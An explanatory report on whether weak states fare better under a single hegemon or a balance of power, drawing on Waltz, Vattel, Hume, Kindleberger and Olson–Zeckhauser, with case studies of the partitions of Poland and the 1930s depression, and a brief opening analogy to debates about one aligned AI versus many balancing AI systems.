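# Whether weak parties fare better under hegemony or under a balance of power

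## What are hegemony and a balance of power, and what does it mean for the weak to fare well?

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about what best protects states that cannot protect themselves. Some think these states are safest when a single power dominates and keeps order, while others think they are safest when several powers hold each other in check. According to EHNE, a digital encyclopaedia of European history, the older ideal, inherited from Rome, was that stability among several states required one to dominate and the rest to submit. From the sixteenth century, Europeans who regarded their states as equal in right opposed that ideal with the balance of power. People in AI safety now have a similar disagreement about whether one aligned AI (a system that reliably acts for the people it is there to serve) or many AI systems that balance each other would protect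 people better.

### Anarchy and the weak party

States live under anarchy, which here means only that no world government makes law for all of them and a threatened state has no police force to call. Anarchy in this sense need not be disorderly, since states under it sign treaties, trade with each other and often keep the peace for decades. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad, makes the usual argument that under anarchy no state can be certain of another's intentions, so each has to rely on its own capabilities. It adds that a weak state standing alone risks predation because strength is so unevenly spread.

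A weak party is an actor that cannot defend itself by its own strength against the strongest actors around it. Most weak parties in world politics are small states, and more than half the members of the United Nations have fewer than ten million people (Thorhallsson and Steinsson 2017, *Small State Foreign Policy*). Population is only a rough guide to weakness, though. Wivel, Bailes and Archer (2014), in *Setting the scene*, define a small state as the weaker part in an asymmetric relationship that it cannot change on its own. If the United States left NATO, the military alliance it leads, every other member's security would change, but if Denmark left, Denmark would feel most of the consequences. Weakness in this sense depends on the relationship, so Romania is weak towards Russia and strong towards Moldova.

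A state in this position has to rely on other states for its safety. It may find that safety in a stronger power's protection under hegemony, or in the rivalry between several powers under a balance of power.

### Hegemony, empire and concert

Hegemony is an order in which one power is strong enough to set and enforce the main rules while the others remain formally independent. Their formal independence separates hegemony from empire. In *Is the U.S. an Empire?*, an essay from the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the historian Paul Schroeder distinguished the two by who has the last word. An imperial power holds final authority over another community's vital political decisions, whether it governs directly or through local clients. A hegemon is "first among equals". The others can reach no final decision without it, and its job is to see that they reach one.

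Hedley Bull, in *The Anarchical Society* (1977), classified the same relationships by how the great power uses force. He called it dominance when a great power habitually uses force against lesser states without regard to their sovereignty, and primacy when it leads them without force or threats, as the United States did in NATO. He reserved "hegemony" for the cases in between, where the great power resorts to force or threats but not habitually, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. Under Schroeder's test, the Soviet case might well count as informal empire. On the broader definition given above, the Soviet and American camps were both hegemonies, because Poland and Belgium each had a government and a seat at the United Nations, and in each camp one power set the main rules.

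Some critics think the distinction between empire and hegemony flatters the strong. The American Conservative's *empire and hegemony* argues that the United States treats other countries' sovereignty as limited when it reserves the right to overthrow their governments, and that calling this hegemony changes nothing of substance. The warning is fair, because a formally independent state can have very little freedom in practice. The freedom of weaker states therefore has to be measured separately from whether an order is called an empire or a hegemony.

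Strength alone does not make a state a hegemon either. A system is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar according to whether it has one, two, or three or more leading powers, regardless of who makes the rules. Project Syndicate's *American Hegemony or American Primacy?* notes that no country in modern history has had as much global military power as the United States, yet the order it led centred on a group of like-minded countries that made up less than half the world. The United States was stronger than the countries outside that group, but it was not their hegemon.

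A concert is an arrangement in which the great powers settle major questions jointly by consultation. The model is the Concert of Europe, which grew out of the Congress of Vienna of 1814–15. Britain, Prussia, Austria, France and Russia met regularly to discuss their concerns and draw up treaties. No single power sets the rules in a concert, and the great powers restrain one another by agreement, whereas in a balance of power they do so by threatening to combine. The difference may be slight for other states. Long (2022), in *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, traces the idea of the "small state" to this period, when European diplomats applied it to the states outside the Concert's deliberations. Those states had to obey rules that others had negotiated. The categories can also overlap in practice. Schroeder elsewhere described Europe after 1815 as a dual hegemony, with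 Britain dominant in the west and Russia in the east.

### Three meanings of "balance of power"

Scholars have long complained that "balance of power" is a vague phrase, and they disagree even about how old the idea is. Little (2007), in *The Balance of Power in International Relations*, traces it to writers on the Italian city states of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Andersen (2016), in *A Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, finds that politicians and diplomats began to use it in public controversy only in the mid-seventeenth century, starting in England. Much of the confusion arises because people shift between using the phrase to mean a distribution of strength, a policy and a system.

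The balance of power can mean the distribution of strength among states, however lopsided. Defense Priorities observes that when American advocates of primacy speak of a "favorable" balance of power, they mean an imbalance in their own country's favour. Analysts estimate the distribution from indicators. The Correlates of War project, an academic data collection, combines six in one index: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. Such an index is an approximation, and it leaves out each side's willingness to suffer, which helps explain how Afghans outlasted Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States.

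As a policy, the balance of power is something governments try to bring about by balancing, which means arming or allying against the most powerful or most threatening state. Britain is the standard example because it repeatedly backed the weaker coalition on the European continent, first against Habsburg Spain, then against France under the Bourbons and Napoleon, and then against Germany. The opposite policy, joining the stronger side, is called bandwagoning.

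As a system, the balance of power tends to restore itself. In Little's account, when a great power shows signs of trying to dominate, the other great powers fear for their own security, ally against it and stop it with their combined power. If every power expects this response, none has much incentive to try, which helps to preserve the balance. Little likens the theory to a self-fulfilling prophecy, though one that events have sometimes refuted, since Napoleon and Hitler both tried to dominate, and coalitions defeated them only after long wars. He also describes a variant without a would-be hegemon, in which one group of states allies to promote its interests, others form a counter-alliance because they fear becoming its victims, and two blocs then face each other.

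Strength may be evenly spread without anybody having intended it, and every government may follow a policy of balancing while the system still fails to correct itself in time. In the balance of power that this report compares with hegemony, no single power can dominate because others can combine to stop it. This definition requires neither equal strength nor peace, and it leaves open how the weak fare. Andersen lists as a standing dispute whether a balance of power secures the independence of all states or only that of the great powers.

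### Balanced globally, hegemonic regionally

Power weakens with distance, so the same period can be one of balance in some places and hegemony in others. Among the great powers, the United States is strongest in the Western Hemisphere, China in East Asia and Russia in Eastern Europe. These three may balance one another globally, but a small neighbour of any one of them may still live under something close to hegemony.

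American presidents once defended this arrangement openly. In the 1840s, while the United States was annexing Texas, the French statesman François Guizot told the Chamber of Deputies that France had an interest in preserving a balance among the powers that divided North America. President James Polk replied that the balance of power "cannot be permitted to have any application on the North American continent". Europe then had five great powers, none of which dominated the others, but that gave little reassurance to Mexico, which had its own dispute with Washington. The Cold War likewise combined the two orders, with a balance between two superpowers and a hegemony inside each camp.

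Long concludes from this pattern that the number of great powers in the world matters less to a small state than its ties with a handful of much larger states. His example is Moldova in the early 1990s. The Soviet Union had collapsed and the world had one superpower, but Moldova was tightly bound to Russia, and that was the relationship that mattered. Wivel and colleagues agree that threats to small states typically arise in their neighbourhood and rarely come from the system as a whole. This is a problem for anyone who sorts historical cases by the number of great powers in the world, because they would class Moldova under American unipolarity even though the power it had to deal with was Russia.

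### Five measures of how the weak fare

The claim that one order is "better for the weak" is unclear until someone specifies in what respect. Two lists in the literature on small states supply most of the criteria. Thorhallsson and Steinsson infer from the disadvantages of small states that they need a peaceful international system, guarantees from the powerful, an open world economy, and institutions that reduce the inequality in negotiations. Wivel and colleagues start with four things that the American theorist Kenneth Waltz said power gives its holder, and infer what the weak lack. A weak state cannot preserve its own autonomy against force, has a narrow range of action, has little say over "which games are being played, and how", and has only a small stake in the system. Together the lists suggest five measures.

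The first measure of how well a weak state fares is whether it survives. A state dies when it loses control over its foreign policy to another state. This measure is narrow, because people can suffer terribly without their state dying, and most can live on unharmed if it does.

States that survive differ in how free they are to decide their own affairs. That freedom covers who governs, what laws they pass, whom they trade with and whose troops they admit.

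Exposure to war needs to be considered separately from survival, because a state can survive a war that ruins it. Belgium survived the First World War as a state, though the western front ran across its territory for four years. Weak parties also suffer from wars between others, and from fighting at home that outsiders stir up.

Material welfare depends heavily on trade. Closed markets hurt small countries more than large ones, because small countries have less of a market at home and have to sell abroad. A weak country can also benefit from a great power's attention. When Iceland became strategically important in the Second World War and the Cold War, Britain and the United States gave it generous economic and diplomatic benefits in exchange for its acquiescence.

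The fifth measure is a voice in the rules, which is different from being well treated. Long asks whether small states that have become safe and rich also have influence, or whether their wellbeing still depends "on the whims of great powers". A state with a voice has some means of defending its gains when a stronger power changes its mind.

An order may do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Thorhallsson and Steinsson report the political scientist David Lake's account of a bargain between the Dominican Republic and the United States, in which the republic gave up considerable autonomy and received economic benefits and security against internal and external threats. On this account, the republic gained by the measures of war and welfare but lost by the measure of freedom. It lost almost all its freedom from 1916 to 1924, when American officers governed the country outright.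 Two people who agree on these facts can therefore reach opposite verdicts if one cares most about order and the other about self-government. All five measures also apply to states, so they can miss how a protected government treats its own people. It may treat them badly, and the protection may be what keeps it in office.

### Two traps in the comparison

A definition of hegemony can settle in advance whether the weak fare well under it. An essay on the History News Network calls legitimacy perhaps the most important attribute of hegemony and counts lack of coercion among its features. Anyone who adopts that definition will find that hegemons treat the weak gently, because a dominant power that bullies its neighbours no longer counts as a hegemon. Schroeder runs a similar risk. He maintains that real advances in peace have gone with choices for "durable, tolerable hegemony", and that leading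 powers which chose empire instead brought on disorder and war. He defines hegemony by authority rather than results, so a historian could in principle apply his definition before knowing how a case came out. But he concedes that the choice between hegemony and empire was debatable in many cases, and in those a historian who knows the outcome can easily choose the label to fit it. Calling hegemony "tolerable" also assumes part of what the evidence should establish.

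Defenders of the balance of power can also define it so that no failure counts against it. If "balance" means a stable equilibrium, they can say the balance had broken down whenever a great war began or a small country was partitioned.

The remedy is to classify an order by features that an observer could have seen before the outcomes for the weak were known: how many strong powers there were, who made the rules, and whether the others could have combined against the strongest. When a hegemon takes over a weak neighbour, their relation becomes imperial, and a strict classifier might count the case as empire instead. Hegemony would then have a clean record on survival simply because its worst results had been excluded. The occupation of the Dominican Republic belongs in the record of hegemony because the occupying power was already the region's dominant state. Likewise, a balance that ends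 in the partition of a weak country still counts as a balance.

The other mistake is to compare an actual order with an ideal one. Little recounts that during the First World War Woodrow Wilson wanted to replace the balance of power, "the great game, now for ever discredited", with collective security under the League of Nations. He was comparing the balance as Europeans had practised it with a league that did not yet exist. The League failed, and by the early Cold War American policy-makers were themselves thinking in terms of a global balance.

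Lake tries to avoid this mistake in the Dominican case. He argues that the proper comparison is with a republic in which local elites were free to fight each other, other great powers to meddle, and rivals from Haiti to Cuba to make demands or go to war, rather than with a sovereign republic that everyone left in peace. This is much more realistic than Wilson's comparison, but it can mislead in the opposite direction, because almost any protector looks good beside the worst thing that might have happened without it. Lake's conclusion is only as strong as the evidence on how likely the fighting, meddling and wars were in the Caribbean of that time.

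## Why might a balance of power protect weak states?

In his account of the Dominican Republic, Lake counts meddling by rival powers among the dangers to a weak state. Advocates of the balance of power think the same rivalry can help a weak state survive. They assume that each great power cares what its rivals acquire, even if it doesn't care about its small neighbours. The historian A.J.P. Taylor wrote at the start of *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe* (1954) that no state had ever been strong enough to absorb all the rest, and that the "mutual jealousy of the Great Powers" had preserved even small states that could not have preserved themselves.

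### The premises

Kenneth Waltz gave the argument its standard modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), where he started from little more than the assumptions that states live under anarchy and want to survive. Older realists such as Hans Morgenthau had pictured the rational statesman as always seeking more power. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz treats power as a means, and thinks a state runs risks if it has too much as well as too little. A weak state can tempt an attacker, while a very strong one can frighten other states into arming and allying against it.

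Which side a state joins depends on whether it puts power or survival first. A state that wanted power above all would join the stronger of two coalitions and share the spoils, but one that wants to survive has reason to join the weaker, because the stronger coalition could dominate its junior members after winning. Waltz added the condition that the weaker coalition, with its new member, must be strong enough to deter an attack. A small state with a hostile army on its border and no ally within reach cannot meet that condition.

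The argument also treats great strength as a danger in itself. Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist whose *The Law of Nations* (1758) became a handbook for diplomats, argued that a state that grows strong through good government has wronged nobody, so its strength alone gives no one a right to attack it. But he thought that if a state could oppress others with impunity, one could almost always presume that it wanted to. He therefore recommended measures short of war. Less powerful sovereigns should form a confederacy and favour one another's trade at the expense of the state they feared. If that state then did anyone even a small injustice, all the others could join the injured party and humble it. Vattel wanted a Europe in which no one ruler was able "absolutely to predominate, and prescribe laws to the others".

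A weak state also needs somebody to act when a stronger one attacks it. In 1806 Friedrich von Gentz, a Prussian diplomat who later played a prominent part in the Congress of Vienna, defined the balance of power as a constitution among neighbouring states under which none can violate another's independence or essential rights without "effective resistance from some quarter" and danger to itself. Gentz denied that this required states of equal size, population or wealth. Vattel also thought such equality unnecessary, and argued that nobody could create it without injustice and that commerce would soon upset it. On their view, a small state can be safe among large ones if other states will help defend it.

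The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought ancient history showed that states usually resist a leading power. In *Of the Balance of Power*, he recounts how Athens supported Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won a great victory at Leuctra in 371 BC, then immediately switched to Sparta's side. The Athenians claimed they acted from generosity, but Hume attributed the switch to jealousy of the victor. He concluded that any leading power in Greece could expect a confederacy against it, often one that included its former friends.

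Rome is Hume's great exception, because it never met a general coalition and subdued its neighbours one after another. Massinissa, a North African king, helped Rome against Carthage, and Hume believed that a simple treaty between the two African powers would have kept Rome out of Africa. He blamed rulers who gratified private passions and failed to see that they were "forging their own chains". Another explanation is that each of these rulers gained something from Rome at the time, while the benefit of stopping Rome would have gone to everybody. If so, clear-sighted rulers might have made the same choice, each hoping that somebody else would do the fighting.

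Waltz's theory has the same gap. He expected balances to form repeatedly, whether or not any government aimed at one, but he did not claim to predict what a particular government would do in a particular year. The political scientist John Mearsheimer considers this a serious defect. In *Reckless States and Realism*, he points out that Waltz allows for states behaving foolishly quite often. International outcomes depend largely on what the great powers do, so a theory that cannot predict their behaviour can hardly be relied on to predict those outcomes. Mearsheimer concludes that Waltz explains how the world should work better than he explains how it does work. The problem is acute for a weak state because a new balance may form only some years after an invasion, when the invaded state may no longer exist.

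### How rivalry can help a weak state

A balance of power protects weak states most directly when great powers stop each other from conquering them. A great power that conquers a weak neighbour gains taxes, recruits and perhaps a harbour, and moves its army closer to the next state's border. Its rivals therefore have their own reason to prevent the conquest, even if the weak state has nothing to offer them.

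Hiero, the king of Syracuse in Sicily, applied this reasoning to his own protector. He was unusual in seeing that a weak state has an interest in the survival of its protector's enemy. Although he was Rome's ally, he sent help to Carthage, Rome's main rival, when Carthage's hired soldiers rebelled. Hume quotes the Greek historian Polybius, who thought Hiero needed Carthage to survive if he was to keep both his lands and Rome's friendship. With Carthage gone, Rome could have done as it liked in Sicily.

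Rival powers may also compete for a weak state's support. In *Small States and the Balance of Power*, a master's thesis by a South Korean army officer, Choi (1995) argues that a small state under hegemony usually has to bandwagon, giving up some autonomy to survive, but that great powers in conflict seek small states as allies. During the Cold War, both superpowers gave such states large amounts of money. One example is American aid to Israel, which Choi attributes partly to the pro-Israel lobby in Washington but more to competition with the Soviet Union.

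Ghincea, in *Power competition will bring new opportunities*, compares the decline of Western dominance to the end of a monopoly. In the decades after the Cold War, a small country that wanted foreign capital or military protection had to accept Western conditions, because nobody else could supply them on the same scale. Now it can borrow from China instead of the World Bank, on different conditions. Ghincea cites Turkey and Hungary as states that have played both sides during the war in Ukraine. But some of the conditions that a government can escape by finding another lender protected its own citizens, and Ghincea warns that governments may use their new freedom to weaken courts and elections.

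A weak state that already has a patron benefits if it can credibly threaten to leave, because a patron that demands too much risks losing its client to a rival. Changing patrons is dangerous, however, as the later history of Syracuse shows. Hiero died in 215 BC, when the Carthaginian general Hannibal was winning in Italy, and his grandson and successor went over to Carthage. The Romans besieged Syracuse. Carthage tried to relieve the city but failed, and it fell in 212.

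Protection of this kind can also make wars longer. Hume complained that Britain was so eager to oppose France that its allies relied on British forces as if they were their own and refused reasonable terms of peace. He blamed British encouragement for the queen of Hungary's refusal to settle with Prussia, and thought a settlement would have restored peace at once. The ally gained a stronger bargaining position, but everybody living near the fighting suffered. Choi similarly thinks great-power conflict generally increases a small state's autonomy but endangers its security.

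### When does a weak state have the casting vote?

A weak state among evenly matched rivals can decide which side wins only in special cases, as a simple model shows. In the model, each state has a number for its strength, and any coalition with more than half of the total wins.

| Strengths | Total | Needed to win | Can the weak state decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 and 1 | 11 | more than 5.5 | Yes. Either great power wins with its help (5 + 1 = 6). |
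| 6, 4 and 1 | 11 | more than 5.5 | No. The strongest wins alone, and the other two together have only 5. |
| 5, 5, 5 and 1 | 16 | more than 8 | No. Two great powers win without it (10), and one great power loses with it (6). |

If three states have strengths of 5, 5 and 1, any two of them can beat the third. The weak state is therefore as important to the result as either great power, though it is only a fifth as strong. Both great powers have reason to bid for its support and to fear losing it.

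Moving a single unit of strength from one great power to the other removes all this influence. If the three states have strengths of 6, 4 and 1, the strongest needs no help and has nothing to fear from the other two combined. This is the model's version of hegemony, and in it the weak state's support is of no use to either great power.

If four states have strengths of 5, 5, 5 and 1, no great power can dominate, yet the weak state can never change which side wins. Any two great powers have a majority, and a single great power cannot reach one by adding the weak state. A balance among great powers can therefore leave a weak state without leverage. A weak state can choose the winner only if the great powers split into two camps whose strengths differ by less than its own. Two or four equal powers can split this way, but three cannot.

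The model also assumes that everybody knows how strong each state is, which no government does. Suppose that two great powers each have an estimated strength of 100 and the weak state has 1. If the estimates were exact, the weak state could decide which side won. But suppose each great power's true strength is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120. The gap between them will be smaller than 1 only about 5 per cent of the time, and nobody can tell in advance when that will be. In the other 95 per cent, one side wins whatever the weak state does. When a state's strength is much smaller than the error in measuring the great powers, its support is worth almost nothing to them, and no sensible government will offer much for it.

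Waltz (2000) argues that competition is more complicated in a multipolar system than in a bipolar one because states are less certain of their relative capabilities. Two superpowers are easier to compare, but they may be so strong that small allies add little to their power. In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz observed that even China could change sides without much effect on the balance between America and the Soviet Union.

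Small states have nonetheless gained a good deal from rival powers, usually by offering something other than extra military strength. Choi notes that some of them are important because of their location. A great power may want to use a small state's port, airfield or mountain pass, or to keep its rival from using it, and an error in counting soldiers does not change the value of such a place. A small state without such an asset should expect to gain much less from the rivalry.

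The model also allows great powers to eliminate a weak state without changing the balance among themselves. If the strengths are 5, 5 and 1, the two great powers can combine their 10 against the weak state's 1, divide it equally and finish with 5.5 each. Three great powers of strength 5 can likewise take a third of it each and remain equal.

### The partitions of Poland

The main objection to the argument is that a great power that fears a rival's expansion can demand an equal share instead of defending the victim. Eighteenth-century diplomats called this compensation and regarded it as a normal way to preserve the balance. Three powers used it to divide all of Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

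Poland-Lithuania was one of the largest countries in Europe but could not defend itself. Its kings were elected, its army was small, and any single member of its parliament could veto a law. Russia was the dominant outside power, and in 1764 Catherine II secured the election of her former lover, Stanisław Poniatowski, as king. Polish nobles rose against Russian influence in 1768, and the Ottoman Empire went to war with Russia that same year, partly because Russian troops were in Poland.

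Russia won so heavily that it alarmed the other powers. Austria did not want Russia to keep the Ottoman provinces on the Danube and threatened to fight. Frederick II of Prussia, Russia's ally, feared being drawn into such a war. He had also long wanted the Polish land that separated the two main parts of his kingdom. He proposed that Russia give up most of its claims against the Ottomans and take territory from Poland, while Prussia and Austria took enough to match Russia's gains. The three governments agreed on the principle of equal shares and signed the treaties in August 1772. Russia received the largest area, Austria the most people, and Prussia a smaller strip that joined its territories. Poland lost nearly a third of its land and over a third of its population. Its parliament approved the loss the following year, with foreign troops in the capital.

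The Polish government then tried to escape by changing patrons. Russia had been at war with the Ottomans again since 1787, and in 1790 Poland signed a defensive alliance with Prussia. In May 1791 it adopted a new constitution that abolished the veto and made the throne hereditary. Catherine made peace with the Ottomans in January 1792 and invaded Poland that May. The Poles asked Prussia for the help it had promised, but Prussia refused.

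In January 1793 Prussia joined Russia in a second partition of Poland. Russia took a huge area in the east, and Prussia took the port of Danzig and a large part of the west, which it claimed as compensation for its war against revolutionary France. Austria received no Polish land this time. Russia and Prussia had offered to support its plan to exchange the Austrian Netherlands for Bavaria, but the exchange never took place.

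A Polish rising under Tadeusz Kościuszko in 1794 gave Poland's neighbours their reason to divide the rest of the country. Russian and Prussian armies defeated the rising, and Austria insisted on a share of the territory. The three powers completed the third partition in October 1795. By then each had made large gains, none had overtaken the other two, and they had not gone to war with one another over the division.

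Great powers continued to use compensation after the partitions of Poland. In the 1860s the Prussian minister Otto von Bismarck answered French and Austrian complaints about Prussia's growth by proposing gains for them at the expense of smaller states. In 1907 Britain and Russia settled their quarrels in Asia and divided Persia into zones of influence without consulting the Persians. Choi finds that small states in the region had more freedom while the two empires were rivals than after the agreement, which suggests that peace between great powers can be especially dangerous for a state that has relied on their rivalry.

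### Did the balance fail in Poland?

Defenders of the balance of power reply that partition happens when the balance has broken down. Gentz regarded the partition of Poland as an abuse that kept the system's outward form but defeated its purpose. By his own definition, there was no balance in 1772, because three states violated Poland's independence and met no effective resistance.

By Vattel's definition, however, there was a balance in 1772. He required only that no single ruler be able to dictate to the rest, and none could, since Austria, Prussia and Russia acted together in imposing the partition on Poland. Gentz's definition rules out a balance that fails to protect the weak, so the useful question is whether a balance in Vattel's sense tends to produce one in Gentz's sense. In Poland it did not, and the three powers' wish to stay equal was one reason for the partition. Maria Theresa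 of Austria disliked the first partition and said so, but her government would not let Prussia and Russia gain territory while Austria gained none.

Another reply, which is partly true, is that Poland lacked a protector. France sent the rebels of 1768 money and officers but no army, and Britain, whose strength was at sea, did nothing of consequence. But other states did side with Poland at critical moments. The Ottoman Empire fought Russia and lost, and its defeat set off the bargaining that led to the first partition. Prussia signed an alliance with Poland, then abandoned it in exchange for a share of the country. To save a weak state, a protector must therefore be near and strong enough to win, and it must want something that the aggressor cannot give it by dividing the spoils.

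Belgium had such a protector in 1870. Britain wanted no Belgian territory, but it did want to keep any other great power from holding the coast opposite its own, so a share of Belgium would not have satisfied it. When France and Prussia went to war, Britain signed a treaty with each, promising to join it against the other if the other violated Belgian neutrality. Both armies stayed out of Belgium. The same British interest did not deter Germany in 1914, although it helped bring Britain into the war. The contrast with Poland suggests that a rival power protects a weak state best when it wants to keep others from taking the territory and would gain little from owning part of it. Neighbours that would all gain from a share can more easily agree to divide the territory, which may help explain why buffer states, those lying between two rival powers, have lost their independence more often than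 other states.

Defenders of the balance can still argue that Poland would have done no better without one, because Russia would have annexed all of it. The years before 1772 are some evidence against this. Russia then dominated Poland, and Catherine had preferred to control the whole country through a compliant king rather than divide it with her neighbours. Poland survived this way, though with little freedom. In 1767 the Russian ambassador arrested leading opponents in Warsaw, including two bishops, and sent them to Russia. Nobody can know how long Catherine would have been content with a client state, and Russia took the most land in each partition.

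## Why might a hegemon protect weak states?

Poland survived as a Russian client only as long as that suited Catherine, so the case for hegemony needs a stronger reason for a dominant power to protect weak states. Hegemonic stability theorists argue that a dominant state gains so much from a well-ordered world that it will maintain that order itself, and that smaller states then benefit while contributing little or nothing. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, credit the idea to three American scholars of the 1970s, Charles Kindleberger, Robert Gilpin and Krasner himself. All three thought that Britain stabilised the world economy in the late nineteenth century, that the United States did so after 1945, and that the world economy did badly between the wars because no state stabilised it.

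Hegemonic stability theory holds that a dominant state keeps the world economy open and stable. It also holds that such a state keeps the peace and upholds rules that protect other states. Kindleberger was concerned with the economic claim, and Gilpin with both. A hegemon could keep its markets open while invading its neighbours, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

### The 1930s without a leader

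Kindleberger was an economist who had helped design the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. In *The World in Depression* (1973) he asked why the slump that began in 1929 was so wide, so deep and so long. He answered, in a passage quoted in Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, that the world economy was unstable unless some country stabilised it, and that in 1929 "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't".

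In Kindleberger's account, a stabilising country had to perform three functions. It had to keep its market open to distress goods, which producers must sell at almost any price because demand has collapsed. It had to make long-term loans abroad, and lend more when business was bad. And it had to discount in a crisis, lending cash against sound assets so that a panic did not ruin otherwise solvent banks. In a 1981 article, *Dominance and Leadership in the International Economy*, he added managing exchange rates and coordinating national economic policies.

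Small and poor countries suffered when no country kept lending and kept its markets open. Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, recounts how the American stock-market boom of 1928 raised interest rates and cut off foreign lending, which hurt Germany, Australia and Argentina. After the crash of October 1929, New York banks stopped financing commodity brokers, and the prices of coffee, cocoa, copper, rubber and other imports fell by 10 to 25 per cent. In June 1930 the United States raised its tariffs, and more than forty countries retaliated.

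Austria's largest bank, the Credit-Anstalt, collapsed in May 1931. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks had set up the year before, tried to organise a rescue but was too small. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend much more in central Europe. France had enough gold to help, but wanted Austria to give up a planned customs union with Germany in return. The panic spread to Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States. Great-power rivalry helped the small states that Choi describes, but it did not help Austria, because Germany had no money to lend and so could not compete with France, which used its loan against Germany.

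Kindleberger himself acknowledged a competing explanation. He wrote in 1988 that the world managed the aftermath of the Second World War better than that of the First because of American leadership, or because economists had learned more, or both. If ignorance was the main trouble in 1931, a willing leader might have made the same mistakes. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, let thousands of American banks fail in those years, so it might well not have known how to save Austria's.

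### Leadership and dominance

Kindleberger preferred the word "leadership" to "hegemony". In the 1981 article he contrasted it with dominance, in which one country can ignore what a second does, but the second has to take account of everything the first does. A leader persuades others, sometimes by pressure or payment, to follow a course that may not suit them in the short run, and it carries more than its share of the costs. He thought too little leadership was a greater danger to the world than too much.

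Kindleberger argued that only a strong state could stabilize the world economy, but he did not think it necessarily would. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) opens its history of the debate with his line "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". The United States was already the largest economy in 1929 and chose not to lead. A weak state therefore needs the dominant power to be willing as well as strong, and can do very little to make it willing. Before the World Economic Conference of 1933, Poland and Belgium were among the countries that proposed remedies to Washington. According to Kindleberger, Americans paid no attention to suggestions from others about how the United States should spend its money.

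### Who pays for a public good?

Kindleberger based his argument on the economics of public goods. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A lighthouse is the standard example, because it guides every passing ship whether or not its owner has paid. Kindleberger regarded a stable world economy as a public good.

Suppose that stability is worth 100 to all states together and costs 30 to maintain. A large state that receives 40 per cent of the benefit can pay the whole 30 and still be 10 better off, so it will supply stability out of self-interest, even if nobody else contributes. The other states receive the remaining 60 and pay nothing, which economists call free riding. A small state with 2 per cent of the benefit, for example, gets its 2 for free.

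Now suppose that stability costs 30 to supply and is worth 100 in total, shared equally among five states. No state will supply it alone, because it would pay 30 to gain 20. Any two could agree to split the cost, each paying 15 and coming out 5 ahead. But the other three would each gain 20 without paying anything, so every state would prefer to be one of those three, and all five may hold out until it is too late.

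The prediction that a hegemon's decline brings disorder follows from the same numbers. A state will pay the whole cost of stability only if it receives more than 30 per cent of the benefit. If the large state's share falls from 40 per cent to 29, it stops paying, even though the total benefit and the cost are unchanged. In practice, stability comes in degrees, so disorder should develop more gradually as a hegemon declines.

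### Small allies and the cost of defence

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied this reasoning to military alliances. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with a common enemy. Each country buys defence until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country. Big Atlantis has more to protect and values each unit more highly, so it buys more. Its forces are already larger than the force Little Atlantis would have bought alone, so Little Atlantis relies on them and buys nothing.

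This result is too stark, because free defence leaves Little Atlantis with spare money, some of which it may spend on defence. It will still usually pay less than its share. The alliance also ends up with too little defence, since each member ignores the benefit of its forces to the others. Olson and Zeckhauser expected an exception in all-out war, when a frightened country wants all the defence it can get. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American strength grew.

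Olson and Zeckhauser tested their model on the fourteen NATO members that had armed forces in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national income on defence, Denmark 3.3 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the percentage it spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. The relationship was statistically significant and persisted when they held income per head constant. By their figures, the United States had about 60 per cent of the members' combined income and did about 71 per cent of their defence spending. In *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, Zeckhauser recalls that the United States paid this much even though the Soviet Union threatened the European allies more.

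With so few countries, one member can change the result substantially. The correlation falls to about 0.36 without the United States and rises to about 0.73 without Portugal. Portugal had the second-smallest economy in the group but spent 7.7 per cent of its income on defence because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. American spending also paid for forces outside Europe, so the totals exaggerate what Washington spent on its allies' behalf.

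Olson and Zeckhauser explain why a large ally can seldom insist on a fairer split of defense costs with a small one. By signing the treaty, the large ally gives up its best threat, which is to leave the small one undefended. It also values its own forces too highly to cut them as a punishment, and it would gain little if the small ally gave in, because the extra contribution would be small.

Unlike a lighthouse keeper, a hegemon can choose whom to protect. Olson and Zeckhauser answer that exclusion is often impractical, because a power only loses when a country that shares its interests falls to the enemy. They judged that defending Belgium cost NATO almost nothing extra once it was defending France and Germany. Ireland could stay outside the alliance and still benefit from having NATO members between it and the Soviet army. Hungary was in the Soviet bloc, and the United States did not intervene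 when Soviet troops crushed its revolution in 1956. A free-riding state is safest if the hegemon would have to protect the territory around it anyway.

### Gilpin on order and decline

Gilpin made the broader security argument in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He assumed that a state tries to change the international system when it expects to gain more than it will lose by trying. From time to time the leading states fight what he called a hegemonic war, a great war over who will run the system. The winner then sets the main rules, including who holds which territory and how states trade. Other states obey partly because they fear the winner and partly because they benefit from the order it provides. They also respect its prestige, by which Gilpin meant its reputation for power, and a state with enough prestige usually gets its way without fighting.

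A weak state can gain from hegemony because a clear ranking of power leaves states less to fight about. If everybody knows that the hegemon would win a war and wants borders left alone, a middling power has little reason to attack a small neighbour. Supporters of this argument most often cite American protection of small states against conquest after 1945. But the hegemon upholds existing borders because they suit it, and it can still violate them itself.

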